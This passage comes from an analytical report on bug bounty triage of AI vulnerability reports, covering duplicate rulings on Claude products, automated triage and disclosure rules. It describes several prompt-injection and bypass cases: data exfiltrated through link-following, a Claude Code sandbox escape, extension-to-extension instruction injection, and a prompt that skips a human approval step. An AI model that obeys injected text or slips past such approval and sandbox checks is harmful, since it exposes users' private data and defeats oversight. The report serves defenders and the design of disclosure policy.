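Thacker accepts that in a small number of products the injection itself is the flaw. His example is an AI system that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. An attacker can often influence what appears in a log, so they could plant text that makes the model ignore a real attack. The harm is that the model reaches the wrong conclusion, even though the system sends nothing to the attacker and uses no tool it shouldn't have. According to Thacker, a person would have to review everything to prevent this, which would defeat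 the purpose of the system. He recommends that vendors improve the system prompt, add filters, train the model better and accept the remaining risk.

In such a product, "prompt injection" accurately describes the root cause, and it is reasonable to merge reports that differ only in wording because the vendor would respond to them all in the same way. A specific defect that the vendor can fix, such as Antigravity's acceptance of forged system messages, could still deserve its own bounty. Thacker's 5% would also be too low for a vendor that mostly sells systems that make decisions without human review.

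### Flaws the vendor already knew about

A report can also duplicate something the vendor's own staff found. Rejecting it is fair in principle, because the vendor shouldn't have to pay for information it already has. Anderson advises vendors to give Intigriti's triagers a list of known flaws in advance. A vendor may still close a report as a duplicate of an unlisted flaw, but Anderson asks it to be fair and explain the decision.

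Researchers usually have no way to check such a ruling. On HackerOne, the program decides whether the second researcher may see the original report. The platform Cantina never shows it. According to Rao's *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*, Cantina will review a ruling if the researcher brings new proof, such as a different root cause or attack path. The researcher then has to show that their report differs from the original without being able to read it.

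*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 9 July 2026) describes a flaw in Claude that led to such a ruling. Claude keeps a summary of what it has learned about a user from past conversations, and can read web pages. To prevent leaks, Anthropic let Claude open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. This rule is close to the fix Thacker suggests for leaks by web request, but letting Claude follow links left a gap. Paul built a site where the sequence of links Claude followed revealed private information. His server recorded his name, employer and hometown, while the conversation on his screen looked normal.

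Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic did not pay a bounty, saying it had already identified the flaw internally. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw by no longer letting Claude follow links on pages it has opened.

Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's claim. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, quoted the company's documentation from September 2025, ten months before Paul published. The documentation listed links from previously opened pages as permitted and warned of a "residual risk" of leaks. Anthropic therefore knew about the permission and knew that the tool was not completely safe, but this doesn't show that it knew the links themselves could carry data out. Willison read the documentation, tested the tool in the Claude app, and concluded that an attacker could not use it to steal data. Anthropic's engineers could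 have missed the gap too when they wrote the documentation. They may well have found it later, but only an internal record would show when.

This dispute is about whether Anthropic found the flaw first. The same-fix test can't settle it, because both sides describe the same flaw and fix. A vendor could give the researcher the date of its internal record. A list of findings that the vendor gave the platform before the report arrived would be stronger evidence, because the platform could confirm the date.

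Whether Paul's report made Anthropic act sooner could also matter. HackerOne's standards recommend a reward when a report about a third-party component leads a program to patch it ahead of schedule. The same principle would make sense for flaws that a vendor has found but not yet repaired. The vendor would owe something if the report prompted it to repair a flaw it had left in a queue, but nothing if it had already scheduled the repair. Programs could also give partial credit. Microsoft gives the second person to report an unpatched flaw half the usual points (90 instead of 180 in its example) and gives later reporters none.

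### Three more rulings on Claude products

Other published disputes of this kind also involve Anthropic, which may only mean that researchers have tested Claude heavily. In one, outsiders can properly check the vendor's claim. Guan found a way past the network restrictions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that let a program limited to approved sites contact others. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that he submitted it through HackerOne on 3 April 2026 and that Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had put the fix in public code on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March. Guan dates the fix to a slightly later version, but the public code is dated and anyone can test the old versions.

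If Anthropic's dates are correct, the ruling was right, but Guan's complaint that the company fixed the flaw quietly is still fair. Anthropic did not mention the flaw in its release notes or give it a CVE, the public identifier for a known flaw. By Guan's account, the flaw had been there since 20 October 2025, so some users had relied on a faulty restriction for more than five months without knowing it. An announcement might also have saved him from reporting a flaw the company already knew about.

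The security company LayerX reported that any other Chrome extension, even one without special permissions, could give instructions to Claude's extension. According to CyberScoop, LayerX reported this on 27 April 2026, and Anthropic replied a day later that it was a duplicate of a flaw it would fix in a future update. LayerX's demonstrations included sending email and sharing private files, according to Shrivastava's *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*. The update of 6 May added approval steps, but LayerX said it could still take control in some situations by switching the extension to a more privileged mode.

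Outsiders can use this to examine the ruling without seeing Anthropic's internal report. If LayerX is right, the planned fix did not stop all of the attack it reported. Anthropic may have known the root cause and fixed it badly, or known only about a narrower flaw. Under HackerOne's and Bugcrowd's guidance, what remained after the fix would count as a new finding in either case.

Manifold Security then found that another extension could imitate a user's click and start one of Claude's preset tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these tasks can reach the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document, though in the default mode the user still has to approve the task. According to TechRadar, Anthropic closed Manifold's report because an internal one already covered the broader problem of what Claude's extension trusts. The attack still worked on 7 July, after eight further releases.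 Manifold's researcher believes one added line of code checking that a click came from a person would have stopped it.

Manifold also reported a flaw in the extension's privileged mode. According to Techlicious, Anthropic closed this report for a different reason, saying that nothing outside its own systems could reach the flaw, but independent researchers dispute that.

The duplicate ruling on the imitated click probably passes the same-fix test, because fully repairing what the extension trusts should also make it reject false clicks. Checking clicks alone, however, would leave the broader problem in place. A vendor can therefore be right to call a narrow report a duplicate of a broad one, yet leave users exposed for months while it works on the larger repair. If Anthropic did add the single line because of Manifold's report, Bugcrowd's principle of paying for each change would support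 a bounty.

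## Who reviews the reports and what they know about machine learning

A reviewer has to know how the product works to decide whether two reports share a root cause, and a triager at an outside platform may know little about that. The vendor's engineers know the product, and the people who train the model know why it might follow instructions in a stranger's email. A report on the email assistant could need all three groups, but it reaches them one at a time, and an earlier reviewer can close it before the others see it.

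### Who sees a report

GitLab lists the people who handle its reports: HackerOne's triage team, GitLab's own security engineers, a security program manager, the product and engineering managers of the affected feature, and the security operations and infrastructure teams. Reports that HackerOne has validated wait in a queue until a GitLab employee takes them on. Nobody on the list is responsible for a language model. If the flaw is in an AI feature, the feature's managers presumably ask whoever looks after the model, but by then two security teams have judged the report.

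At Elastic, which sells search and security software, several programs review a report before an engineer does. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, HackerOne's AI screens each report and forwards only those it rates as worth validating. Elastic's own AI then analyzes the report, a second AI reviewer challenges the analysis, and software sometimes tries the reported attack. An engineer makes the final decision on every report that gets this far.

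Some vendors have a separate route for AI reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found nine that actively encourage AI reports. Of those nine, five have a dedicated channel and three have a separate track within an existing program. A separate channel should get reports sooner to people who understand models, but someone first has to decide which channel each report belongs in. Reports of indirect prompt injection are easy to misroute because the model misbehaves and private data also leaves the product. This happened with Rehberger's report on Claude's Files API, where the reply called a data leak a model safety issue.

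Details can also get lost between reviewers. The platform's triager has the researcher's full report, but the vendor's engineers may start from the triager's summary. If the summary is only "prompt injection, not reproduced", the engineers can't find the original attempt in the vendor's logs because they don't know when it happened or which account was used. If the model team then receives only the reported message, it may train the model to resist that message while nobody fixes the tool that sent the data.

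The loss is most complete when a report never arrives, as happened with PromptArmor's reports on Notion and OpenAI. The European platform YesWeHack advertises this kind of filtering. Its *Scaling Bug Bounty triage in the AI era* promises that every report reaching a customer "has already been validated, reproduced and assessed in context". This saves the customer a lot of work on ordinary flaws, but when a flaw appears only sometimes, the customer won't hear about an attack that failed when the triager tried it.

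### What a reviewer needs to know

To judge a prompt injection, a reviewer must determine who wrote the instructions the model followed and what the model could do next. For the email assistant, the instructions came from a stranger and the assistant could contact an outside server. Most of this is ordinary security reasoning, but the reviewer also needs to know how models differ from other software, for example that the same message can fail and then succeed. A web security specialist could probably learn this in a few days.

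To judge a filter bypass, the reviewer has to know what the filter protects. Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that jailbreaking only "impacts a user's own session". But if a filter checks web pages for an agent that can read a mailbox, getting past it is a step toward stealing the mail. YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2* (2026) describes this as the difference between a "cosmetic guardrail bypass" and an injection that an attacker can exploit. Many filters are themselves models that score a text and block it if the score is above a threshold, so a message that scores near the threshold may get through after a trivial change.

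Reviewing a claimed data leak takes more knowledge of models, because the model may have made up the data, as may have happened with Gemini. A reviewer who doesn't know this could pay a bounty for made-up data, and one who does could dismiss a real leak. Reviewers can avoid both mistakes by asking for evidence from outside the model.

Reviewers need expertise in machine learning to check reports of some AI flaws. Model extraction means copying a model by asking it many questions, and to check a report of it, a reviewer has to measure how closely the copy's answers match the original's. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from, and checking for it can involve training a model with and without those examples. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, model extraction was in scope in nine of ten mentions and data poisoning in six of seven. Vendors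 therefore ask for some of the reports that general triagers are least able to check.

### Do triagers lack this knowledge?

Pen Test Partners, the firm that reported the flaws in Eurostar's chatbot, makes the most direct complaint. Munro (2026), in *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, writes that the firm often has trouble with junior analysts at bounty platforms, who do not always recognize how severe a flaw is. This makes it harder to get the report to the affected organization. He also sees a skills gap inside the organizations. He thinks a badly written scope makes things worse, because the platform may then ignore an important finding on the grounds that "computer says no".

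Munro's account is believable, but it is weak evidence about AI reports because he is writing about vulnerability reports in general and gives no cases or counts. His firm also has a stake in how severe others consider its findings. In the Eurostar case, someone who works on a tool for testing AI applications thought most of the findings were not vulnerabilities, so inexperience isn't the only possible reason for a low rating.

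The platforms say they have specialists. YesWeHack says it has run dozens of programs covering AI systems and that its analysts have learned to judge AI reports over years of practice. It lists the kinds of flaw they have validated, including poisoned documents that made a model expose other users' data. The list is specific enough to be credible, but it appears in an advertisement, with no figures for how many analysts have this skill or how often they are wrong. HackerOne's 2025 guide lists "AI/LLM" among one team lead's skills, along with web, network and blockchain security, but a researcher can't tell from this who will open their report.

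*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) describes a HackerOne system that chooses an analyst for each report based on the analyst's skills, the report's severity and the researcher's record. HackerOne extended it to all standard triage after February 2026, so the closures of the Claude and Notion reports in late 2025 may be weak evidence of how the platform works today. The system can send an AI report to an AI specialist only if it identifies the report as one. A report about a page that loads images too early could just as well go to a web specialist, which might have been better in Notion's case.

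Unclear rules may explain wrongly closed reports better than reviewers' lack of machine learning knowledge does. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 companies had no channel for reporting flaws and that only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. Prompt injection came up 14 times, ten times as in scope and four times as out of scope. At most of these companies, then, even an expert triager would have had to guess how to treat an AI report. The share of companies that mention AI has probably risen since the data ended in August 2025, because companies were adding AI rules quickly.

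The rules that did exist often allowed a triager to reject an unreliable attack. Eight companies excluded AI findings without a demonstrated effect, seven excluded expected model behavior, and five excluded findings that could not be reproduced. Meta excluded findings that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Microsoft defined one type of attack as an input that gives a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". A triager who closes a report of an occasional failure under such wording is following the rules.

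Unclear rules can't explain all of the published cases, though. Anthropic and Google are among the nine companies that Piao and colleagues praise for clear and active support, yet researchers disputed both companies' rulings in October and November 2025. Some of these disputes may have arisen because the two companies' products are heavily tested.

This evidence does not clearly show that a lack of machine learning knowledge causes many bad closures. The Claude and Notion reports, for example, described familiar flaws in ordinary software. A platform could test this by giving its triagers old AI reports with settled outcomes, half with the program's original rules and half with clearer ones. If the clearer rules removed most of the errors, machine learning training would matter less.

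### What 9,942 public reports show about rejections

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied rejections on a larger scale in *From Reviewers' Lens*, though not for AI products in particular. They collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports from 316 programs. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of them and rejected 1,400. They asked two large language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, to sort the reports into valid and invalid. They also trained RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model, on four fifths of the reports and tested it on the rest.

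| Method, on the 1,989 test reports | Accuracy | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 91.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek | 78.9% | 84.6% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, after training | 88.1% | 95.6% | 42.5% |
| Accepting every report | About 86% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is calculated simply from the share of valid reports, yet it is higher than the accuracy of either large model, so the models' results are much less impressive than they look. The results also depend on an unusual mix of reports. About 86% of the public reports were valid, whereas HackerOne says that 60–80% of all submissions are invalid. If GPT-5 kept the same error rates on valid and invalid reports in a queue where 70% are invalid, it would be right only about 47% of the time.

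The models failed mostly on plausible but out-of-scope reports and on reports with little text that relied on screenshots or video. Both kinds are common with AI products, where a researcher's main evidence may be a recording of a chat.

Past cases made GPT-5 much better at spotting invalid reports. For information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the data, the team sorted the reasons reviewers had given for rejecting reports, then showed GPT-5 up to three similar old reports with the reason for any rejection. The share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 89%. But about four in ten of the reports it now rejected were valid. Giving it a list of what was in scope, without past cases, lowered accuracy to 70%. The method is harder to apply to AI flaws, because programs have fewer past cases to show and may have ruled wrongly on some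 of them.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether reviewers favor researchers with good reputations. They found 259 pairs of similar reports that received different rulings. The researcher with the higher HackerOne reputation received the better ruling in 155 pairs (60%), and the researcher with the lower reputation did in 66 (25%). In the rest, the two had equal scores. Among pairs with unequal scores, the researcher with the higher reputation did better 70% of the time.

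The team then looked at borderline cases, meaning reports that RoBERTa classified as invalid. Reviewers had accepted 59% of these from the more reputable half of researchers and 31% from the other half. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more lenient toward people they trust.

The gap has other possible explanations. HackerOne raises a researcher's reputation when a program accepts a report, and the team took the scores from public profiles, so the rulings may have caused some of the gap. Experienced researchers probably also send better reports, with video evidence that a text model can't see, so even a fair reviewer would accept more of their reports that the model had rejected. Similar reports can also deserve different rulings. In the team's main example, two people reported the same weakness, which lets another site trick visitors into clicking on a hidden page. Palo Alto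 Software fixed it, while the Kubernetes project marked it Informative because no sensitive action was possible on its site. The researchers' scores were 8,342 and 44, but the Kubernetes ruling may have been right.

If the effect is real, it matters most for reports that a triager can't reproduce. Without a server log or other outside record, the triager has to decide how far to trust the researcher, and someone who knows machine learning well but is new to bug bounties has little reputation to rely on. HackerOne also uses researchers' records deliberately. Lee says they help the company prioritize trusted researchers over new accounts that only run automated tools. That is a sensible way to sort a crowded queue, but it puts a newcomer's odd finding further back.

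### How AI-written reports use up reviewers' time

Many of the reports in that queue now come from AI systems. Most concern ordinary software rather than AI products, but the same people have to read both. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so reading them all would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. One full-time engineer has perhaps 1,000 hours in six months. Most of the review time goes to reports that Elastic closes as Informative or Not Applicable.

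Other vendors also say that reports take longer to review than to generate. The database company Turso, which ended its bounty in May 2026, says in IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* that a bad report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer. Nitu writes in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that reviewing one report at the software company Splunk could take two or three hours, and a complex one five or six.

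If an attack works one time in five, a triager needs 14 tries for about a 95% chance of seeing it work. At two minutes a try, that would take 28 minutes, about as long as an Elastic engineer spends on a simple report. A triager is unlikely to find that time when hundreds of other reports are waiting, most of them probably wrong.

According to Lee, HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, 130% more than a year before. In October its triage team handled about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. AI agents now process close to half of all reports. If volume is 2.3 times what it was and agents take half, people have about 15% more reports to read, and the easy ones no longer reach them. HackerOne has also hired more analysts, so each may not have more reports than last year, but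 Lee does not say how long an analyst spends on each one.

Lee's timeline, which describes January 2026 as a "human-only submission era" and dates AI-driven volume from February, is too simple, because the Node.js team had already received more low-quality reports over the December holidays than it could handle. But other platforms also report a jump in volume. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), Immunefi, which specializes in cryptocurrency, received 136% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier.

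It is less clear whether the reports have become worse. Intigriti (2026) reports no decline in quality in its own data, and HackerOne says in a press release that the share of findings confirmed as exploitable has held steady at about 25%, but Elastic sees more noise. These accounts may be compatible, because Lee says that public programs and those with open-source code have had the largest increases. Even if quality is steady, reading twice as many reports takes twice as long.

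The best independent evidence comes from ordinary bug reports. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 of them from 101 open-source projects, using language models to label the reports and people to settle disagreements. AI had visibly played a part in 0.7% of the reports in 2024 and 11.1% by September 2026. These AI-assisted reports were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but reviewers were no more likely to confirm them. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the demonstrations that AI had written to reproduce a bug, compared with 5.1% of the others.

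Maintainers took about one fewer action per report on bugs that AI had found by itself than on comparable reports, and 62% of the AI reports had no clear verdict. Some of these concerned subtle flaws that take longer to confirm, so this doesn't prove that maintainers ignored them. But a reviewer might understandably now trust a clear, complete report less and a working demonstration more. This is bad for someone reporting an intermittent flaw, because the demonstration will usually fail even if the report is excellent.

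Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for reviewers at the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, lists signs that AI wrote a report, including a demonstration without any code, a long explanation of possible harm, and a description of a hypothetical design weakness. These signs are useful for browser reports, but an honest report of prompt injection may show them too, because the attack can be a paragraph of plain English and the weakness is partly one of design. A triager who applied them to the email assistant report would distrust that report before testing it.

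*Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), from the software development newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, is by someone who triages 20 to 40 reports a week. The writer says that almost all of them are now written by AI, and that the experience has taught them to push back harder on false positives. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that programs can screen out bad reports by asking for a working demonstration. He accepted that this may exclude some types of flaw, but thought they would typically be the less important ones. That may be true of ordinary software, but it seems wrong for an AI assistant that sends a user's private mail to a stranger on one try in five.

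Limits on the number of reports can also exclude real flaws. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Italian company Bynario found a serious flaw in macOS with ChatGPT's help but could not report it because Apple had capped submissions. The $200K is the upper end of an estimate by Bynario's chief executive. Apple has since contacted Bynario.

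### How automated triage works

Elastic built its own triage system to deal with the volume. The system works in two phases on separate temporary machines, so that the one running an attacker's instructions has no access to other reports. In the first phase, Claude reads the report and goes through eight stages:

1. It summarizes what the researcher claims.
2. It decides whether this is a security problem or a misunderstanding of the product.
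3. It asks who a realistic attacker would be, what access that person already has, and what the attack would add.
4. It checks that Elastic still supports the affected product and version.
5. It scores the severity under CVSS.
6. It decides whether software could reproduce the flaw.
7. It recommends reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information.
8. It checks its own reasoning, mainly for signs that it has adopted the researcher's view of the flaw.

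A second AI reviewer then forms its own opinion before it reads the analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes straight to an engineer. Elastic added these checks partly because, in over 30% of analyses, early versions had adopted the report's language without verifying it.

In the second phase, software installs the relevant Elastic products, runs the researcher's steps and interprets the result. The machine shuts down after 30 minutes. By default, neither the products nor the program running the attack can reach the internet. Elastic says the first phase rejects roughly 70% of reports. It says in one place that about 30% of all reports go on to reproduction, but in another that only about 40% of those that pass the first phase do, or 12% of the total. Reproduction confirms the flaw about half the time. A typical report costs about $2.

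Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports and found it agreed with the engineers' rulings 85% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 764 the engineers had rejected. If they had rejected 70%, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time. On a smaller sample, after several rounds of tuning, the system's precision was 68%, which normally means the engineers had rejected about a third of the reports it accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the system was right, because repeating an engineer's mistake counts as agreement. Elastic says it has not yet collected enough results from live reports to publish them.

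### A flaw that appears one time in five

If a system like Elastic's received the report on the email assistant, and the leak worked on one try in five, the third stage would probably help. The attack lets a stranger who can only send an email get private mail, which is a clear security problem even if the report is full of references to prompts and models.

Elastic also tells the system how often it has accepted each type of flaw, and the system requires more evidence for types with low acceptance rates. This works if the past rulings were good. If triagers had closed earlier injection reports because the attack failed on a single try, the system would require more evidence for the next one.

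Reproduction is the larger problem, because a single run would miss this flaw 80% of the time. Elastic describes reproduction as giving a "concrete yes-or-no answer" and mentions no repeated runs. It attributes failures to old product versions or to behavior that turned out to be expected, which assumes that the steps give the same result each time. After a missed run, an engineer would read that the attack had failed in a clean test environment, which sounds much more conclusive than one failed try by a busy triager.

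The test environment would also need changes. Many products send requests to a model on another company's servers, so they would not work offline unless Elastic allowed an exception. Confirming the leak would require a stand-in for the attacker's server, so that software could check whether the summary had arrived. Elastic also stops the attack program after five minutes, which leaves about 21 seconds for each of 14 tries. That may be enough for a short reply but not for an agent that takes many steps.

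Repeated testing would not be hard to add to automated triage. Software can run an attack 14 or 100 times and count how often the data arrives, and the slow installation would happen only once. Automated triage could therefore become the best way to check intermittent flaws, but someone has to set it to repeat the attack and report a rate.

Splunk's system has a rule that would help in the meantime. Nitu requires the system to have positive proof before it calls a report a duplicate, a false positive or the result of a customer's own settings. A ruling that a product works as designed must match the documentation, the code, the settings or an observed result. Without such proof, the report stays incomplete and a person has to look at it, so a report whose attack failed once should stay open. Nitu tested and corrected the system on hundreds of runs over two months, but he deliberately gives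 no accuracy figure because it would mean little without a defined set of reports and known answers.

Reports of prompt injection are also hard for an AI to triage because they contain the attack. Elastic considers instructions hidden in a report the most likely way to attack its triage system, but an honest researcher reporting prompt injection has to include such instructions. The system might follow them or mistake the researcher for an attacker. Elastic limits the damage by not letting the AI send messages or change anything outside its own machine, so an engineer would see a confused analysis as a strange internal comment.

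HackerOne gives its software more authority by letting its agents close reports on their own. According to HackerOne (2026), the agents check submissions for noise, scope and duplicates. Lee says that they close only clear cases, marking them as spam, duplicate, Informative or Not Applicable, and that they match or beat human analysts on these simpler rulings. He does not give separate results for reports about AI products. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews the report. HackenProof, another cryptocurrency platform, goes further. It told Ng that AI triages 70% of its submissions without human involvement and that it aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026.

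## What researchers do after a report is closed

A researcher who disagrees with a closed report can add evidence, ask the platform for a second review, write to the vendor, publish the finding, or take it to an organization outside the platform. Platform rules restrict most of these routes, and a researcher can lose their account for using some of them.

### Asking the platform to look again

The easiest option is to add evidence, but it has to be something the triager can check. Under HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, triagers close a report as Not Applicable if it relies only on a video or if they cannot reproduce the flaw. A second recording of the email assistant leaking its summary would therefore do little. The log of the server that received the summary, with the time and result of every attempt, would be more useful.

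Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* describes a button that researchers can use at most twice per report to send new evidence or request a re-evaluation. Withdrawn requests count toward that limit. Bugcrowd promised a reply within 48 to 96 hours when it introduced the button, according to its *New Feature Alert*. A researcher whose attack works only sometimes should have the log and the counts ready before using the first request.

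The researcher can usually send the request to either Bugcrowd or the vendor, but only Bugcrowd accepts requests about reports labeled Not Applicable. PromptArmor's report about OpenAI's log viewer had that label, and OpenAI had never seen the report. Under the current rule, PromptArmor's request would have gone to Bugcrowd, which had closed the report.

Bugcrowd is also testing an appeal process, which is not yet open to everyone. *Making an Appeal on a Submission* allows one appeal per report, within a year of submission, and a senior engineer from outside the original review decides it. A new reviewer helps more if the first one misunderstood the flaw than if the attack happened to fail when the first one tried it. If an attack works 30% of the time and two reviewers each try it once, it will fail for both of them 49% of the time.

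HackerOne's equivalent is mediation, in which its staff review a dispute between a researcher and a program. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the researcher needs a Signal score above zero and must ask within three months of the closure. Reports closed as Informative or Not Applicable earn no points, so a newcomer whose first report gets either label cannot use mediation. HackerOne also has less influence over programs that do not buy its triage service.

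The researcher has to say what the program did wrong, for example that it broke a promise on its policy page or departed from industry standards. This is difficult when the triager could not reproduce an attack, because HackerOne's rules tell triagers to close such reports. It is easier to argue that a report was in scope. PromptArmor's report on Notion AI, which HackerOne closed in December 2025, showed data leaking out of the workspace. At the time, Notion accepted prompt injection reports that demonstrated an effect on security, and it gave that kind of leak as its example.

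HackerOne gives two accounts of what happens after a researcher requests mediation. Its guide for researchers says the request triggers an email asking the program to settle the matter within three business days. *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, written for organizations, says mediators with a background in security analysis review the report first and may then contact the program. If the first account is right, a mediation request would have brought PromptArmor's finding to Notion's attention, but PromptArmor doesn't mention making one.

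The only figure on outcomes dates from 2022, when a HackerOne representative told TechTarget that 74% of valid mediation requests that year were decided in the researcher's favor. HackerOne decides which requests are valid, so the share of all requests that succeed is probably lower. Few of those disputes can have involved AI products. HackerOne can also pay a researcher from its own Make It Right Fund if it believes a program handled a report badly, but this does not require the vendor to fix anything.

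### Writing to the vendor

In its policy, Notion tells researchers to use HackerOne mediation for any closed report and refuses to review one through its security address or customer support "under any circumstances". GitLab's standard reply to researchers who email about a ruling, *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*, sends them back to the original report and to mediation.

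These rules are reasonable for most reports. A vendor pays a platform to filter out invalid submissions, which would be pointless if every rejected researcher could email the security team. But the rules also make the platform's mistakes harder to correct. Notion had a fix running the night it learned of PromptArmor's finding, so an email in December might have saved more than a week.

HackerOne penalizes researchers who contact a program's staff about a report outside the approved channels, with a warning for the first violation and a permanent ban for the fifth. HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists direct messages on LinkedIn as a violation. Pen Test Partners finally reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn after its first report had disappeared, which would have broken HackerOne's rules.

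### What a researcher may publish after a rejection

Rejected reports stay confidential on the large platforms. HackerOne requires the program's explicit approval before a researcher publishes details of any closed report, including those closed as Informative, Duplicate or Not Applicable. According to its FAQ, this applies even if the researcher disagrees with the ruling. Bugcrowd also applies its disclosure policy to Not Reproducible and Out of Scope submissions. A vendor can therefore decide that a report describes no vulnerability and still forbid the researcher to discuss it.

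*The Disclosure Gap* (2026), by an independent researcher who takes part in programs on five platforms, compares their terms as of March 2026. The table combines its findings on penalties and on Intigriti and YesWeHack with the platforms' own current documents.

| Platform | Who must agree to publication | If the vendor refuses or never answers | Penalty for publishing anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, usual settings | The vendor | A refusal is final; after 180 days of silence the researcher may publish, unless the program's policy forbids it | Final warning, then a permanent ban |
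| HackerOne, "Disabled" setting | The vendor, whose default answer is no | The report stays private | The same |
| Bugcrowd | The vendor | No deadline | Four penalty points, enough for a temporary suspension |
| Intigriti | The vendor and Intigriti | No deadline | Liability for damages |
| YesWeHack | No procedure for asking | No deadline | Five of the researcher's seven points, which brings a one-month suspension |

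HackerOne has weakened its 180-day rule. The 2019 version allowed a researcher to publish if the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline. The July 2026 version, in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, allows this only if the vendor has ignored a formal request for 180 days while the researcher followed up at least every 30 days, so a vendor can now keep a report private by refusing the request.

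Even when a vendor does not respond, it is unclear whether the researcher may publish. Under the standards, any such publication must follow the Code of Conduct, which requires the program's approval. Under HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions*, a program's own policy also overrides the standards. Notion's policy forbids researchers to discuss vulnerabilities, even resolved ones, outside the program without its consent, so PromptArmor's article broke the rules unless Notion had agreed to it.

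*The Disclosure Gap* proposes that every platform let researchers publish after a fixed period, such as 180 days, regardless of the report's label. Its author would benefit from such a rule, but the complaint about indefinite secrecy is fair. Secrecy protects very little if the vendor is right that a report shows no flaw, and if the vendor is wrong, users remain exposed while nobody works on a fix. The best argument for confidentiality is that some rejected reports describe real flaws that attackers could exploit as soon as the reports are published. That justifies a waiting period, but it is hard to see how it justifies permanent secrecy.

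Researchers can avoid some of this by reporting directly to the vendor from the start. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* advise this for anyone who wants to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope finding. The advice is of limited use for AI flaws, because a researcher often learns that a finding is out of scope only when the triager closes the report. By then the researcher has already assigned the rights in the findings to Bugcrowd.

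Researchers break these rules partly because publishing can get a ruling reversed, as it did with the Claude Files API and Notion AI. Munro complains that junior analysts misjudge reports. He also warns that when overloaded programs ignore valid findings, some researchers publish them without notice or sell them to criminals who trade in access to companies' systems, but he gives no examples or numbers.

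### Bargury's argument against private reporting

In April 2025 the security researcher Michael Bargury argued on his blog, mbgsec, that privately reporting every successful prompt injection protects nobody. After a vendor blocks one wording, another soon works, so users are no safer. They may be worse off, because they believe the problem is solved and see no reason to limit what their agent can do.

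Bargury compares prompt injection to malware. A general-purpose operating system will always be able to run harmful programs, so nobody reports each new virus privately to Microsoft or Apple. Researchers share it quickly, usually as a hash, a short fingerprint that security software can use to recognize the file. He regards injection as the result of a design choice, since making an agent more capable also makes it riskier. He argues that companies need to see real attacks to decide how much to let an agent do, and that vendors will not hold back risky features without public pressure.

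The comparison between injections and file hashes has two weaknesses. A hash lets defenders block a file without giving anyone a copy, but a published injection is the attack itself. Defenders can also load a hash into their security software, whereas users of a hosted assistant usually have no filter to update. Publishing the text of an injection may therefore help attackers more than it helps users. Describing its effect and the permission it abused would give customers most of what Bargury wants them to have, though a skilled attacker could probably work out the text from that description.

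His argument also fails when the vendor can repair a specific defect, as two published cases show. According to GCVE, a public database of known flaws, an attacker could use prompt injection to read private issues (entries in a project's task list) in GitLab's software. The flaw affected releases from version 16.0 onward, and GitLab fixed it in three new versions. A researcher had reported it through GitLab's HackerOne program, according to CIRCL, which runs a similar database. When the record appeared in February 2025, customers who run their own copies could install an update. If the researcher had published at once, attackers would have had a working method before those customers had a fix.

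The second case is a flaw in a set of Amazon tools for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the human approval step and then run code on the computer hosting the agent. GCVE published the flaw in August 2026 and advised users to upgrade to version 0.8.5, which removed it.

Bargury would probably accept both examples. He writes that private disclosure helps when a vendor can fix the flaw, and that reports should concern an agent's architecture instead of a particular prompt. But the researcher has to know which kind of flaw it is before the vendor has looked. Both of these flaws are in the same official category, for software that fails to separate outside text from instructions to a model, so a researcher could not have used the category to tell them apart.

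If the vendor rules that the behavior is intended, it does not plan to fix it, and Bargury's case for telling users is strong. A ruling of "not reproducible" means only that the triager did not see the attack work. The flaw may have a simple fix that nobody has considered, and publishing the method would expose users before the vendor has begun to fix it. For an intermittent flaw, a private report with a firm deadline is probably the better choice, but most platforms do not allow one.

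### Sending one report to many organizations through FLARE-AI

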